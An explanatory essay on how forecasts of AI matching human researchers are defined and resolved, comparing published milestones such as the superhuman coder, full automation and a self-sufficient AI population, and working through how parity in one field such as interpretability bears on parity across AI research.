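# Defining when AI matches human researchers: milestones for one field and for AI research as a whole

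## What a claim that AI matches researchers leaves open

"AI will match interpretability researchers by 2029" is a forecast about one branch of AI research: interpretability, which studies what happens inside a trained model and how this produces the model's behaviour. Two informed people can read the forecast, both think it likely, and disagree afterwards about whether it came true. Suppose that in the autumn of 2028 an AI system gets forty interpretability problems with known answers and solves more of them than a group of doctoral students does. Suppose too that every interpretability team still employs people, who pick the questions and throw out a good part of what the system produces. One reader counts the forecast as fulfilled, because the system beat researchers at research. The other counts it as failed, because no team could do without its researchers. Neither has a fact wrong.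 They attached different events to the word "match". (Even the date is loose: "by 2029" could mean before the year starts or before it ends.)

In forecasting, a milestone is a stated level of AI ability or use whose arrival date people try to predict. The interpretability forecast concerns a domain-restricted milestone, which is limited to a named field or kind of work. A forecast that AI will match researchers across all of AI research, or experts in all cognitive work, concerns a general milestone. Vague definitions cause problems for both kinds. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement about dates to forecasters having different events in mind. For example, a computer scientist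 who predicts such AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is predicting when the system will exist and the second when it will change the economy. They also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions when they use the same definition.

### How a forecast gets a verdict

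A forecasting question asks whether or when a stated event will happen, and people answer with a probability or a date. Its resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened, and its resolver is the person, panel or body that applies them. On Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, only the site's administrators may resolve a question. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* forbid question writers to give that power to themselves or to other members. The guidelines also tell writers to define their terms without fear of pedantry, work through edge cases, and name a fallback in case a data source disappears. Metaculus normally rejects a question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

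The guidelines also use a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant who could see the future could say definitively that the event did or didn't happen. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as a question that is hard to settle this way, because nobody has defined what an AI's goal is or how to tell one goal from another. The interpretability forecast has the same problem, because a clairvoyant who saw the forty solved problems and the fully staffed teams still would not know how to answer.

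Ordinary words can cause this. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, events that fall months apart. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that, as the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sells" and "restaurant" covered, and an arbiter had to settle the matter.

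Sarma and colleagues point out that a prediction platform has to pick something concrete and verifiable, which narrows the target and makes it easier to reach. They think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those in expert surveys. A question about the forty problems would be easy to resolve, but it might no longer be about what people wanted to forecast.

### The work that AI would have to match

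AI research here means all the research and engineering that produces better or safer AI systems, including coding, running experiments and choosing directions. The most detailed public breakdown is *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. It lists more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company and is modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by the tasks they involve. The tasks fall into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Some are as specific as watching a training run and restoring it when something breaks. Epoch AI also rates how automated each task is, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. Its staff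 assigned the ratings by judgement and describe them as quite subjective.

LLM development is the part of AI research that builds and trains large language models, the kind of system behind current chatbots and agents. It includes a model's initial training and the refinement that follows, known as post-training, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a growing source of improvement. Interpretability is a separate part of AI research. An interpretability researcher usually starts from a model that somebody else has trained and tries to work out why it behaves as it does. The two fields involve much of the same work, such as writing code for experiments and reading the results. But a developer may have to keep a large cluster of chips running for weeks, while an interpretability researcher has to judge whether an appealing explanation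 of how a model works internally is true.

### The choices inside the word "match"

The boundaries of interpretability are unclear. Tracing the internal signals that accompany a false answer plainly counts as interpretability. Turning those signals into an alarm for a product may be interpretability or safety engineering, and making the tracing software run faster may be neither. Where a field's boundaries are drawn can change how well AI appears to perform in it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's November account of AI in its own research, reports that agents working alone had a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for inference and serving, the software that delivers a finished model's answers to users. Defining LLM development to exclude serving would leave out one of the weakest results.

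A claim that AI matches researchers may also leave open the comparator, meaning the humans against whom the AI is measured. Entry-level staff, the median specialist and the best person in the field set different standards, and parity means only that the AI does the stated work as well as whichever of them the definition names. The comparator's tools matter too. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), an article on the news site Infobae, reports an internal OpenAI poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. The poll measured whose help the researchers preferred, so it doesn't show whether the model could do the researchers' own work.

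A definition also needs to specify the unit of work. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small copy of GPT-2, an early language model, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. In interpretability, a small unit might be finding the part of a model that retrieves a certain fact. A larger unit is a project that starts with a vague question and produces a result other people can use. A whole job also includes choosing the next question and dropping unproductive ones. A system could pass tests on every small unit and still fail at the whole job, because those tests don't cover choosing which questions to pursue.

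A good success rate can make it easy to forget to ask how much human help the AI was allowed. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The same post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reported that over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A scorer who allows corrections will credit those tasks to the AI, while a stricter one will credit them to the AI and the people together. Their joint work is better described as uplift, which is how much more or faster people produce with AI than without it. Uplift can be large even when the AI would soon get stuck on its own.

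Cost, speed and reliability belong together because a developer can often trade one for another, for instance by running a system ten times and keeping the best answer. Some definitions set numbers for cost and speed. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes a level at which AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks that can be done remotely, while being at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. Reliability needs its own number too, because the same result can pass one threshold and fail another. OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which meets a 40% threshold but not a 50% one. The evaluation group METR uses a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled human's work,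 that an AI completes at a stated success rate, and a forecaster can learn very little from it without that rate.

An ability shown in a test may be years away from use. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in ordinary work and from its measurable effects on society. When American factories adopted electricity, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption, although they warn that software spreads much faster. A milestone defined by use could also arrive before one defined by parity. For example, a short-staffed interpretability team may give its routine experiments to a cheap, available system even if the system is worse at them than the team's own researchers.

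A claim that AI matches researchers also leaves open whether AI must match a fixed list of tasks or whatever researchers are doing when the claim is judged. The difference grows over time because lists go out of date. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* sorted researchers' descriptions of their work in 2024 into six areas, one of which was studying other people's research. Epoch AI's 2026 scheme puts external work under analysis and makes decisions about what to pursue a separate phase. Epoch AI warns that some listed tasks, such as writing a memo of key findings, may become unnecessary if AIs can inform one another in other ways, and that AI might advance research by routes unlike any human workflow. AI could therefore complete a fixed list while researchers spend their days on something absent from it, such as checking what the AI produced. If the standard is instead whatever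 researchers currently do, parity can keep receding while nearly all of the old job is automated, because people drift towards the tasks that AI does badly, and those tasks make up more and more of their work.

With just two options for each of these seven choices, the forecast about interpretability researchers already has 128 readings.

### Why the wording matters in late 2026

For years, vague milestones mostly led to arguments among forecasters, but companies now announce that they have reached milestones and set dates for the next ones. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and also wants mandatory safety rules. OpenAI itself argues that the law should require AI companies to publish indicators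 of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI.

Legislators in the United States have begun to write bills around the same ideas. In August 2026 two members of the House introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, under which the federal standards institute, NIST, would track whether AI systems can "autonomously facilitate or conduct" AI research. The bill neither defines that phrase nor sets a threshold. A coding assistant arguably facilitates research already, while conducting it could mean running a project from start to finish. The vagueness does limited harm here because the bill asks NIST to follow a trend, and companies would remain free to stay out of federal testing, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. The wording matters more in the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable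 Military AI Act of 2026*, which covers the Defense Department's use of AI and counts previously undisclosed "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems" among the model behaviours that make up a covered incident. The bill's opening section defines eighteen terms but does not define this phrase.

If a law bans a type of AI, its definition of that type determines what is a crime. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, described a planned bill from Representative Ro Khanna that would prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader prohibition in September, on artificial superintelligence. The official summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, extends the term to systems that match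 or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". In The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, a news report on the same proposal, the threshold is AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. A system that equalled people in a dozen fields and trailed them in thirty could meet the first definition but would not meet the second. The bills were still in committee when The Standard reported on them. It said reckless breaches of certain provisions would carry a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

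These bills and the most-watched forecasts refer to broad abilities, but the evidence covers one field or one kind of task at a time. Someone will eventually have to decide whether a milestone reached in one field counts as the general one. If a panel in 2028 finds an AI system equal to the median interpretability specialist on whole projects, without human help, that finding alone would not resolve the question "Will AI match human researchers across AI research?" as yes, unless the criteria allow one field to stand for the rest. A forecaster with the same question would be right to raise the probability, but the size of the increase is harder to settle. Bengio and colleagues describe current systems as "jagged", excellent at some hard tasks and poor at others that look simpler, which is a reason for a small increase. A reason for a larger one is that the same general-purpose model may do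 the work in both interpretability and language model development, and the abilities it used in the first might also apply to the second.

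## Published definitions, from automated coding to general expertise

The milestones that forecasters of AI research use most range from coding to research as a whole to all expert work. None is specific to interpretability, so readers have to check a milestone's exact wording to tell whether an interpretability result counts towards it. Some of the wording has changed since 2025.

### Coding, without the choice of what to try

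The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a sequence of milestones in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, its scenario of AI taking over AI research. The first is the superhuman coder, which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines as AI that can do "any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does", but much faster and more cheaply. (An AGI company is one trying to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything.) Under the full definition, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power, or compute. Each agent must on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the time counted includes any the agent spends repairing its code.

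The definition covers carrying out experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run. It includes coding tasks from any human researcher's area of expertise. For example, it includes writing an interpretability team's code to trace a signal through a model, but not deciding which signal to trace. Because the speed condition is an average, an AI could be slow at the coding one small subfield needs and still qualify.

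The companion paper *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates that superhuman coders would make AI software progress about five times as fast. This is far less than the speed-up in coding itself, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss the results and choose what to do next. The fivefold figure is a prediction about the milestone's effects, not part of its definition, so coders that only doubled the pace of research would still be superhuman coders.

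AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) made a different milestone its headline, the automated coder, which can do all of a leading project's coding, "replacing the project's entire coding staff". In the hypothetical test, today's company loses all its human coders and the AI gets 5% of the compute. The AI passes if work goes as fast as it would have gone with the human coders and no AI. On paper this is a much lower bar. A workforce of superhuman coders would do the work of 900 top engineers for every engineer on the staff (30 times the number, at 30 times the speed), whereas automated coders only have to equal the staff.

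Lifland nevertheless calls the older milestone "similar but somewhat stronger", which makes sense if AI becomes cheap and fast soon after it becomes good enough. In 2025, his median estimate was that an AI able to do the coding at human cost and speed would need another 6.9 months of progress, at the 2024 rate, to meet both thresholds of 30, with a range of one month to four years. Comparisons between forecasts for the two milestones have to allow for that gap.

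The wording changed again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point when a company would "rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's later 2026 update uses nearly the same wording: a company "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding". If managers care only about speed, this is the same comparison as before, between AI alone and human coders alone. But managers also care about wages and who is accountable for failures, and these concerns could favor either choice. The short 2026 version also omits the compute limit and the fixed date for the human side of the comparison.

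Neither version requires that a company could dismiss its coders without losing output, although "fully automate" suggests this. AI working alone only has to match people working alone. In the later update from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that when the milestone arrives, people with AI will be coding about 20 times as fast as people without it. Taken at face value, this means that a company that dismissed its coders that day would lose 95% of its coding output, leaving it no worse off than a company that kept its coders but gave up AI.

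### Research taste, and research as a whole

The superhuman AI researcher differs from the coder in this sequence by having research taste, the skill of setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the April 2025 version, it can do "the job of the best human AI researcher", again 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many agents. It must also be able to do the same, on average, for the jobs of other top researchers with complementary skills.

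Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the size and speed of this workforce in their scenario, where they projected that the fictional leading company would have compute equal to ten million H100s, a widely used AI chip, in 2027. Five per cent of that compute would run about 200,000 copies of a model. Because one agent may use several copies at once, they treated these as 50,000 agents working at 30 times the rate of the best humans. The 50,000 is about 30 times the number of researchers the company would have in a projection that ignores automation. They ignored automation because otherwise the company could change the milestone by hiring fewer people or dismissing some, even if its AI stayed the same.

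The December 2025 version also drops both factors of 30 from this definition. Using 1% of the company's compute, the AI must now contribute as much research taste to the project as a staff whose members are all as skilled as the top researcher. It must also qualify as an automated coder using 5%. The compute budget for taste is smaller because people currently put more labour into coding than into choosing experiments. The short definition is still sweeping, since it describes an AI that makes "all human researchers obsolete".

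Both versions measure AI against the staff of one leading company and concern software, so they leave out chip design. They aren't limited to large language models, but research on other kinds of AI counts only to the extent that the company does it. A university group that works on robot control is excluded. Interpretability research counts if the company has a team for it, although no condition mentions it. Kokotajlo and Lifland list interpretability once, alongside machine-learning theory and evaluations, as work that many AI researchers could advance quickly because it doesn't involve costly experiments. Their measure of progress is improvement in turning compute into capabilities, so a discovery about why a model gives false answers would count only if it helped make models more capable.

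Definitions of AI that surpasses the best human measure its lead using the gap between human researchers, since there is no better human to compare it with. The superintelligent AI researcher is better than the company's top researcher by twice the gap between the top researcher and the median one. In April 2025 this gap was a ratio. Kokotajlo and Lifland had asked former and current employees of AI companies how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best researcher instead of the median one, and the median answer for research taste was 3.25 times. Applying that ratio twice gives about ten, so a superintelligent researcher would have roughly ten times the effect of the best human.

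The December version measures distance in standard deviations, a unit for how far someone is from the middle of a group. The condition is *s*(AI) − *s*(top) = 2 × (*s*(top) − *s*(median)), where *s* is the position in standard deviations. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above it. The definition is exact, but no one could apply it by testing people, because fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that good. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests imagining an unlimited supply of researchers from parallel Earths.

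A much simpler milestone for the same domain appears in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa. He doesn't separate coding from research taste. He treats AI research as a collection of tasks and defines the milestone as the automation of more than 99% of them, with no human comparator and no mention of subfields. In his model, research output depends on human labour *L*, compute *C* and the automated share of tasks *f*:

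output = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help. As AI takes over tasks, people move to those that remain. When half the tasks are automated, each remaining one gets twice the labour, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as much. But with no people, *L* is zero and so is the output, however close *f* comes to 1, so in this model a company with 99% of its research automated would find that research would stop if it dismissed its staff. This follows from the assumption that AI work on one task can't make up for missing work on another, which Kwa chose to be conservative. A real system would probably do the last 1% badly instead of leaving it undone. Still, the share of tasks that AI performs is a poor guide to how well the company would manage without its researchers.

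### Taking the people away

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra defines "full automation" of AI research through a thought experiment about the leading AI company. If the company dismissed all its technical staff and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks were "slowed down by less than 25%", AI research would count as fully automated. She calls the 25% pretty arbitrary and points out that a larger number would make the milestone easier to reach and a smaller one would make it harder.

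The definition covers all the work of the technical staff, including interpretability, but counts a loss only if it would show up on benchmarks, which Cotra does not list. If the benchmarks measure what models can do, a company could meet the definition even if its interpretability team were impossible to replace, because its models would keep improving for some time without anyone understanding them better. The same is true of research on other kinds of AI that the benchmarks don't cover.

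Cotra also expects people to keep a role under full automation. She pictures human researchers giving teams of thousands of agents broad goals that would each take a person several years, such as finding optimisation algorithms that learn from fewer examples. This is slightly at odds with the thought experiment, in which the company has dismissed everyone who knows enough about the field to set such goals. Anyone writing a question based on her definition would have to specify whether any people stay to choose research directions.

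In Planned Obsolescence, she later placed the 25% test on a scale with three thresholds. She starts with farming, where machines do an enormous amount of the work but would stop without people to operate them. *Adequacy* is the first point at which a sector produces anything without people. *Parity* is the point at which removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people would. *Supremacy* is the point at which removing the people would speed it up, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the computer.

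Parity, as Cotra defines it, compares two workforces. AI may reach it while people are still much better at many important subtasks, so it differs from AI doing specified work as well as a specified kind of researcher. The AI Futures Project's automated coder is very close to Cotra's parity, but restricted to coding.

As an invented example, suppose the company's rate of progress is 100 with people and AI together, but would be 50 with AI alone and 40 with people alone. The company is past adequacy, because 50 is more than zero, and past parity, because 50 is more than 40. It falls short of full automation, which requires more than 75 with AI alone, and far short of supremacy, which requires more than 100. Cotra describes full automation as somewhat beyond parity, which would be true in most cases but not all. If the rate were 78 with AI alone and 80 with people alone, the company would pass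 the test for full automation without reaching parity, because either workforce alone could sustain most of the progress.

Cotra applies the thresholds to two domains, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers the chips, the factories that make them, the makers of the factories' equipment, the power plants and everything else that goes into producing and running AI systems. AI could reach supremacy in research, which takes place mostly on computers, before it reaches adequacy in production, which includes physical work such as repairing power lines. Adequacy in research might pass unnoticed, because no company would hand its research over to AI that could only just do it. Cotra wrote in 2026 that she wouldn't be totally shocked to hear that AI had already reached adequacy in research.

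### Making the people faster

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines its lower levels by uplift. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company, for making more powerful AI, as having its employees run three times faster, and a "10x AI" is as useful as having them run ten times faster. The company may spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries, and it gets a reasonable time, such as six months, to fit the AI into its work. The baseline is the same employees with only the AI that was publicly available in January 2023, so the standard doesn't change as everyday tools improve.

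The levels cover only the software side of AI research. Greenblatt calls leaving out hardware a pragmatic simplification. The levels don't mention interpretability or any other subfield. They measure uplift, so a company could have a 10x AI and still depend completely on its researchers.

3x labour does not mean 3x progress either. Greenblatt assumed that 40% of AI progress comes from software and that compute shortages would cancel 25% of the gain from extra labour. With these figures, the pace of progress is 0.4 × (1 + 2 × 0.75) + 0.6, or 1.6 times the normal pace. For a 10x AI, he estimated about 3.2 times. Leaving compute out of the definition lets forecasters discuss the AI itself without debating how scarce compute will be.

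In the comments, one reader questioned what counts as "labour". The reader pointed out that companies train reasoning models partly on data that earlier models generate or grade, and that the method might not work without those models. If so, employees working at double speed without the earlier models might get less done than employees working at normal speed with them, and a model as old as the one that graded the data might already count as a 2x AI. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees might do or would typically do, and admitted that this made the definition less precise. The reader then raised the opposite problem. An AI might be mediocre at employees' usual tasks but so good at mass-producing training material that progress accelerated sharply, while its rating stayed below 2x. One suggested fix was to count either a doubling of ordinary labour or an increase of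 more than 50% in overall progress. Greenblatt also offered a narrower definition, limited to research engineering, which researchers could in principle measure in uplift trials.

### Experts in everything

Greenblatt placed top-human-expert-dominating AI (TEDAI), the level with the conditions on speed and cost, above his 10x level. Two details of the definition are meant to keep the arrival of such AI from distorting the comparison with experts. Greenblatt compares the AI with experts who have only the tools of January 2023, because an expert with a newer AI could simply defer to it, and the AI would then be compared with itself. He also first required the AI to cost half as much as the expert, but loosened this condition after noticing that once AI outperformed experts, wages would fall and compute prices would rise until employers had little reason to prefer one over the other.

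The AI Futures Project uses nearly the same name, TED-AI, for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". A hypothetical test from December 2025 defines that phrase. The system gets today's economy, the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It passes if it can fully automate 95% of US jobs that people can do remotely. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI compute. Cotra's version requires a single system that, in any domain, beats the world's leading expert at reaching difficult long-term goals, at comparable cost and speed. Her examples of such experts include Einstein in physics and Kissinger in statecraft.

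The definitions differ in whether they are sure to cover a small field. Very few Americans work in interpretability, so all their jobs could fall within the 5% that the AI Futures Project's test leaves out, and "virtually all" could exclude them too. Cotra's "any domain" covers every field, which also makes it harder to satisfy, because the milestone isn't met if AI falls short in even one speciality.

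Greenblatt later wrote that he wished he had included AI capable of fully automating AI research as a separate level, probably below TEDAI. An AI at the TEDAI level could do all AI research if cost were no object, but reaching that level may also require fixing every weakness the AI has compared with people, and he gives vision as an example. An AI that works through code, text and tables of results might replace a company's researchers but still interpret images too poorly to match expert radiologists.

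For its last milestone, artificial superintelligence, the AI Futures Project again requires the AI to exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, but now at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its test again uses 95% of remote jobs. The project also redefines the median professional's level as the median that people who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, would reach if they all trained professionally in the task. Without that change, the standard would depend on how many people entered each profession and how good they were. The change would matter a good deal in a tiny field such as interpretability, where the best and the median may be a few dozen colleagues apart.

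### A milestone with no research in it

Cotra has come to distrust phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all", because people interpret them very differently. In Planned Obsolescence, she proposes a milestone that avoids them, a self-sufficient AI population. The population consists of AI systems and the chips, factories, power supply and robots they depend on. It is self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly died.

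The definition doesn't mention any field of research or compare AIs with humans. The AIs would eventually have to invent new technology as materials ran short or the environment changed. But they could do so very differently from human researchers, and they might never need to understand their own workings, so the definition doesn't require interpretability research, even implicitly. It does require deployment. If AIs could run every power plant but people still ran them, the AI population might not survive the loss of those people, and the milestone would not be met. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can, and she thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

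The boundary of the infrastructure is less certain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the interviewer Clara Collier finds it hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy, because someone also has to mine the ores and move them. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would take over most such jobs together. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, doubts that robots will soon match the human hand or last as long as a human body between repairs. He adds that much of what keeps a chip factory running is knowledge its workers have never written down.

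Cotra accepts that the milestone would come late and suggests weaker versions, such as an AI population that a given number of people could sustain by following the AIs' instructions. She has thousands of people in mind, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because work such as mining in Chile needs people on site. Even the strict version may be hard to date, because Cotra expects a period when a few people still do odd jobs throughout the system and no one knows whether it could continue without them.

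The table runs roughly from the narrowest domain to the broadest.

| Milestone | Domain | Comparator | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, Lifland and Jurkovic | Coding in AI research | The company's best engineer, at 30 times the speed and with 30 agents per engineer | Its code only |
| Automated coder, AI Futures Project | Coding at the leading AI company | The whole coding staff, working without AI | Its code only |
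| Superhuman AI researcher, AI Futures Project | Software side of AI research at a leading company | A staff whose members all equal its top researcher | Not named; included if the company does it |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, AI Futures Project | The same | The top researcher, plus twice the distance from median to top | Not named |
| 3x and 10x AIs, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* | Software side of AI research | The same employees with the AI of January 2023 | Not named |
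| More than 99% automation, METR | All tasks in AI research | None; a share of tasks | Not named |
| Full automation, Planned Obsolescence | Technical work at the leading AI company | The existing staff and AI together, less 25% | Counts only if benchmarks reflect it |
| Adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI research, Planned Obsolescence | AI research | In turn: no progress at all; people without AI; people with AI | Not named |
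| Top-expert-dominating AI, AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | Could fall among the exceptions |
| Artificial superintelligence, AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best human, plus twice the distance from median professional to best | Could fall among the exceptions |
| Adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI production, Planned Obsolescence | Everything that goes into making and running AI | The same three as for AI research | Not named |
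| Self-sufficient AI population, Planned Obsolescence | All the work, physical and mental, that keeps AI in existence | None | Not required |

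## When parity in one field implies parity in others

A forecaster who uses evidence about one field to predict a milestone covering many needs a view of how the fields' parity dates are related. If AI reaches parity in field *i* on date *T*ᵢ, then it matches researchers in *some* field on the earliest of these dates, min(*T*ᵢ), and in *every* field on the latest, max(*T*ᵢ). The date for a named field, such as interpretability, may be the earliest, the latest or anything in between.

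A forecaster might give each of five fields (interpretability, LLM development, computer vision, robot control and safety evaluations) a 60% chance of parity by the end of 2029. If the fields are independent, the probability that at least one reaches parity by then is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, and the probability that all five do is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But if either all of them reach parity by the deadline or none does, both probabilities are 60%. Two people can therefore agree about each field and still give 8% and 60% for AI research as a whole.

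Fields share models, chips and money but also have difficulties of their own, so neither extreme is realistic. As a rough middle case, suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each field has a 90% chance of parity if it is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Each field still has a 60% chance overall.

| How the fields are related | Some field | Interpretability | Every field | Every field, once interpretability has reached parity |
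|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99% | 60% | 8% | 13% |
| Shared pace of progress | 92% | 60% | 30% | 49% |
| All together or not at all | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The last column shows how much a forecaster's estimates should change after a panel finds parity in interpretability. If fields share a pace of progress, the chance for every field rises from 30% to 49%, because the finding makes fast progress more likely. If the forecaster learns only that AI has matched researchers in some field, the chance rises to just 32%, because at least one field would probably reach parity even if progress were slow. A company that tests AI in many fields and announces its best result provides this weaker evidence.

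The chance of parity in every field also depends on how many fields are listed. With ten independent fields instead of five, each still at 60%, it drops to 0.6%, though nothing about AI has changed. The order in which fields are likely to reach parity matters too. If AI companies automate LLM development first, parity in interpretability would be good evidence that LLM development had already reached it, but parity in LLM development would be much weaker evidence about interpretability.

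### General milestones that can leave a field out

A milestone that requires parity in every field implies parity in interpretability by definition. Many general milestones instead set a condition on a total, which AI can meet while being weak in one field. For example, Cotra's test for full automation allows any slowdown on benchmarks of less than 25%. Suppose that interpretability contributes 3% of a company's progress on the benchmarks, and that AI working alone would lose another 15% of that progress across all the other work. The company would pass with a loss of 18% even if its AI's interpretability work were worthless.

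Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a threshold for automated research that a model can cross in two ways. According to the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company's safety policy sets the threshold at replacing all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerating AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace. The replacement condition covers anyone who works on interpretability, but AI could meet the acceleration condition without matching the researchers in any field, by making them much faster.

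Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in practice. So much talent and compute already goes into improving models that, in its view, a dramatic acceleration would require either AI broad enough to replace many senior researchers or extreme specialised abilities in core areas, which staff would notice. This argument is reasonable for LLM development but less reassuring for interpretability, because AI could replace many senior researchers without replacing those who work on interpretability.

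### Whether LLM development brings the rest with it

Some forecasters treat parity in LLM development as nearly the same event as parity in every field. One reason is that the same general-purpose model serves every field. The other is that AI that can do LLM development can build better models, which can then learn whatever their predecessors could not. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, predicts that the skills of a system capable of automated AI research would transfer to the rest of science.

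How soon the better models would learn the rest depends heavily on their sample efficiency, or how well they learn a new task from limited data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe how the gap could close suddenly. An AI good only at raising benchmark scores might, while doing so, discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. Progress in a narrow area would then quickly lead to progress elsewhere.

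Parity in AI research may not bring immediate parity in other fields, because companies have less reason to train models for them. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that serious AI companies are trying to automate one job, AI research, and have little reason to automate others except to raise or earn money. Between 2019 and 2023, training on broad internet text improved models at almost everything. Companies now rely more on carefully chosen data and practice tasks, so the essay expects less improvement in abilities that nobody trains for. It predicts a year or two in which public models fall well short of their potential in work unrelated to AI research, followed by rapid automation of that work. If this is right, parity in other fields will probably come soon after parity in LLM development, but not at the same time. The essay offers no measurements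 to support the length of the delay.

Other obstacles could lengthen the delay. AI companies have ample records of their own research but may lack data on how people do other work. Some fields also depend on long chains of trial and error, in which each experiment determines the next. More intelligence can't make a physical experiment run as fast as a computation. Robot control has this problem to some extent, although much of its trial and error can happen in simulation.

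Research taste is difficult to train because the evidence on whether an idea was good may arrive long after someone had it. But LLM development needs taste too, so if AI reaches parity on whole LLM projects, including the choice of what to try, somebody has already found a way to give it taste in one field. It is still uncertain whether a good sense of which training experiments to run helps in choosing which questions to ask about a model's internals. If the milestone covers only carrying out other people's experiments, AI may reach it with no taste at all, and reaching it would then be little evidence of parity in other fields.

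Cunningham and colleagues put the disagreement into a model. They separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which affect the economy. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level. When it rises by 1%, the rate of further improvement changes by *a*% directly, for example because ideas get harder to find or build on one another, and by another *b*% because the more efficient algorithms yield AI that is better at narrow work. With staff and compute held fixed, algorithmic progress keeps accelerating if

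*a* + *b* > 1

Broad capabilities don't appear in this condition at all. For them to accelerate too, the condition is

*a* + *b* + *d* > 1

where *d* measures how the benefit of algorithmic gains to broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. It is negative if each further gain does less for them than the one before. With invented values of 0.3 for *a*, 0.9 for *b* and −0.4 for *d*, the totals are 1.2 and 0.8, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate while broad capabilities do not. The economists call their clean division between narrow and broad a strong simplification. METR (2026), in a note by two of them, lists abilities specific to AI research among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but says that the evidence for none of those reasons is overwhelming.

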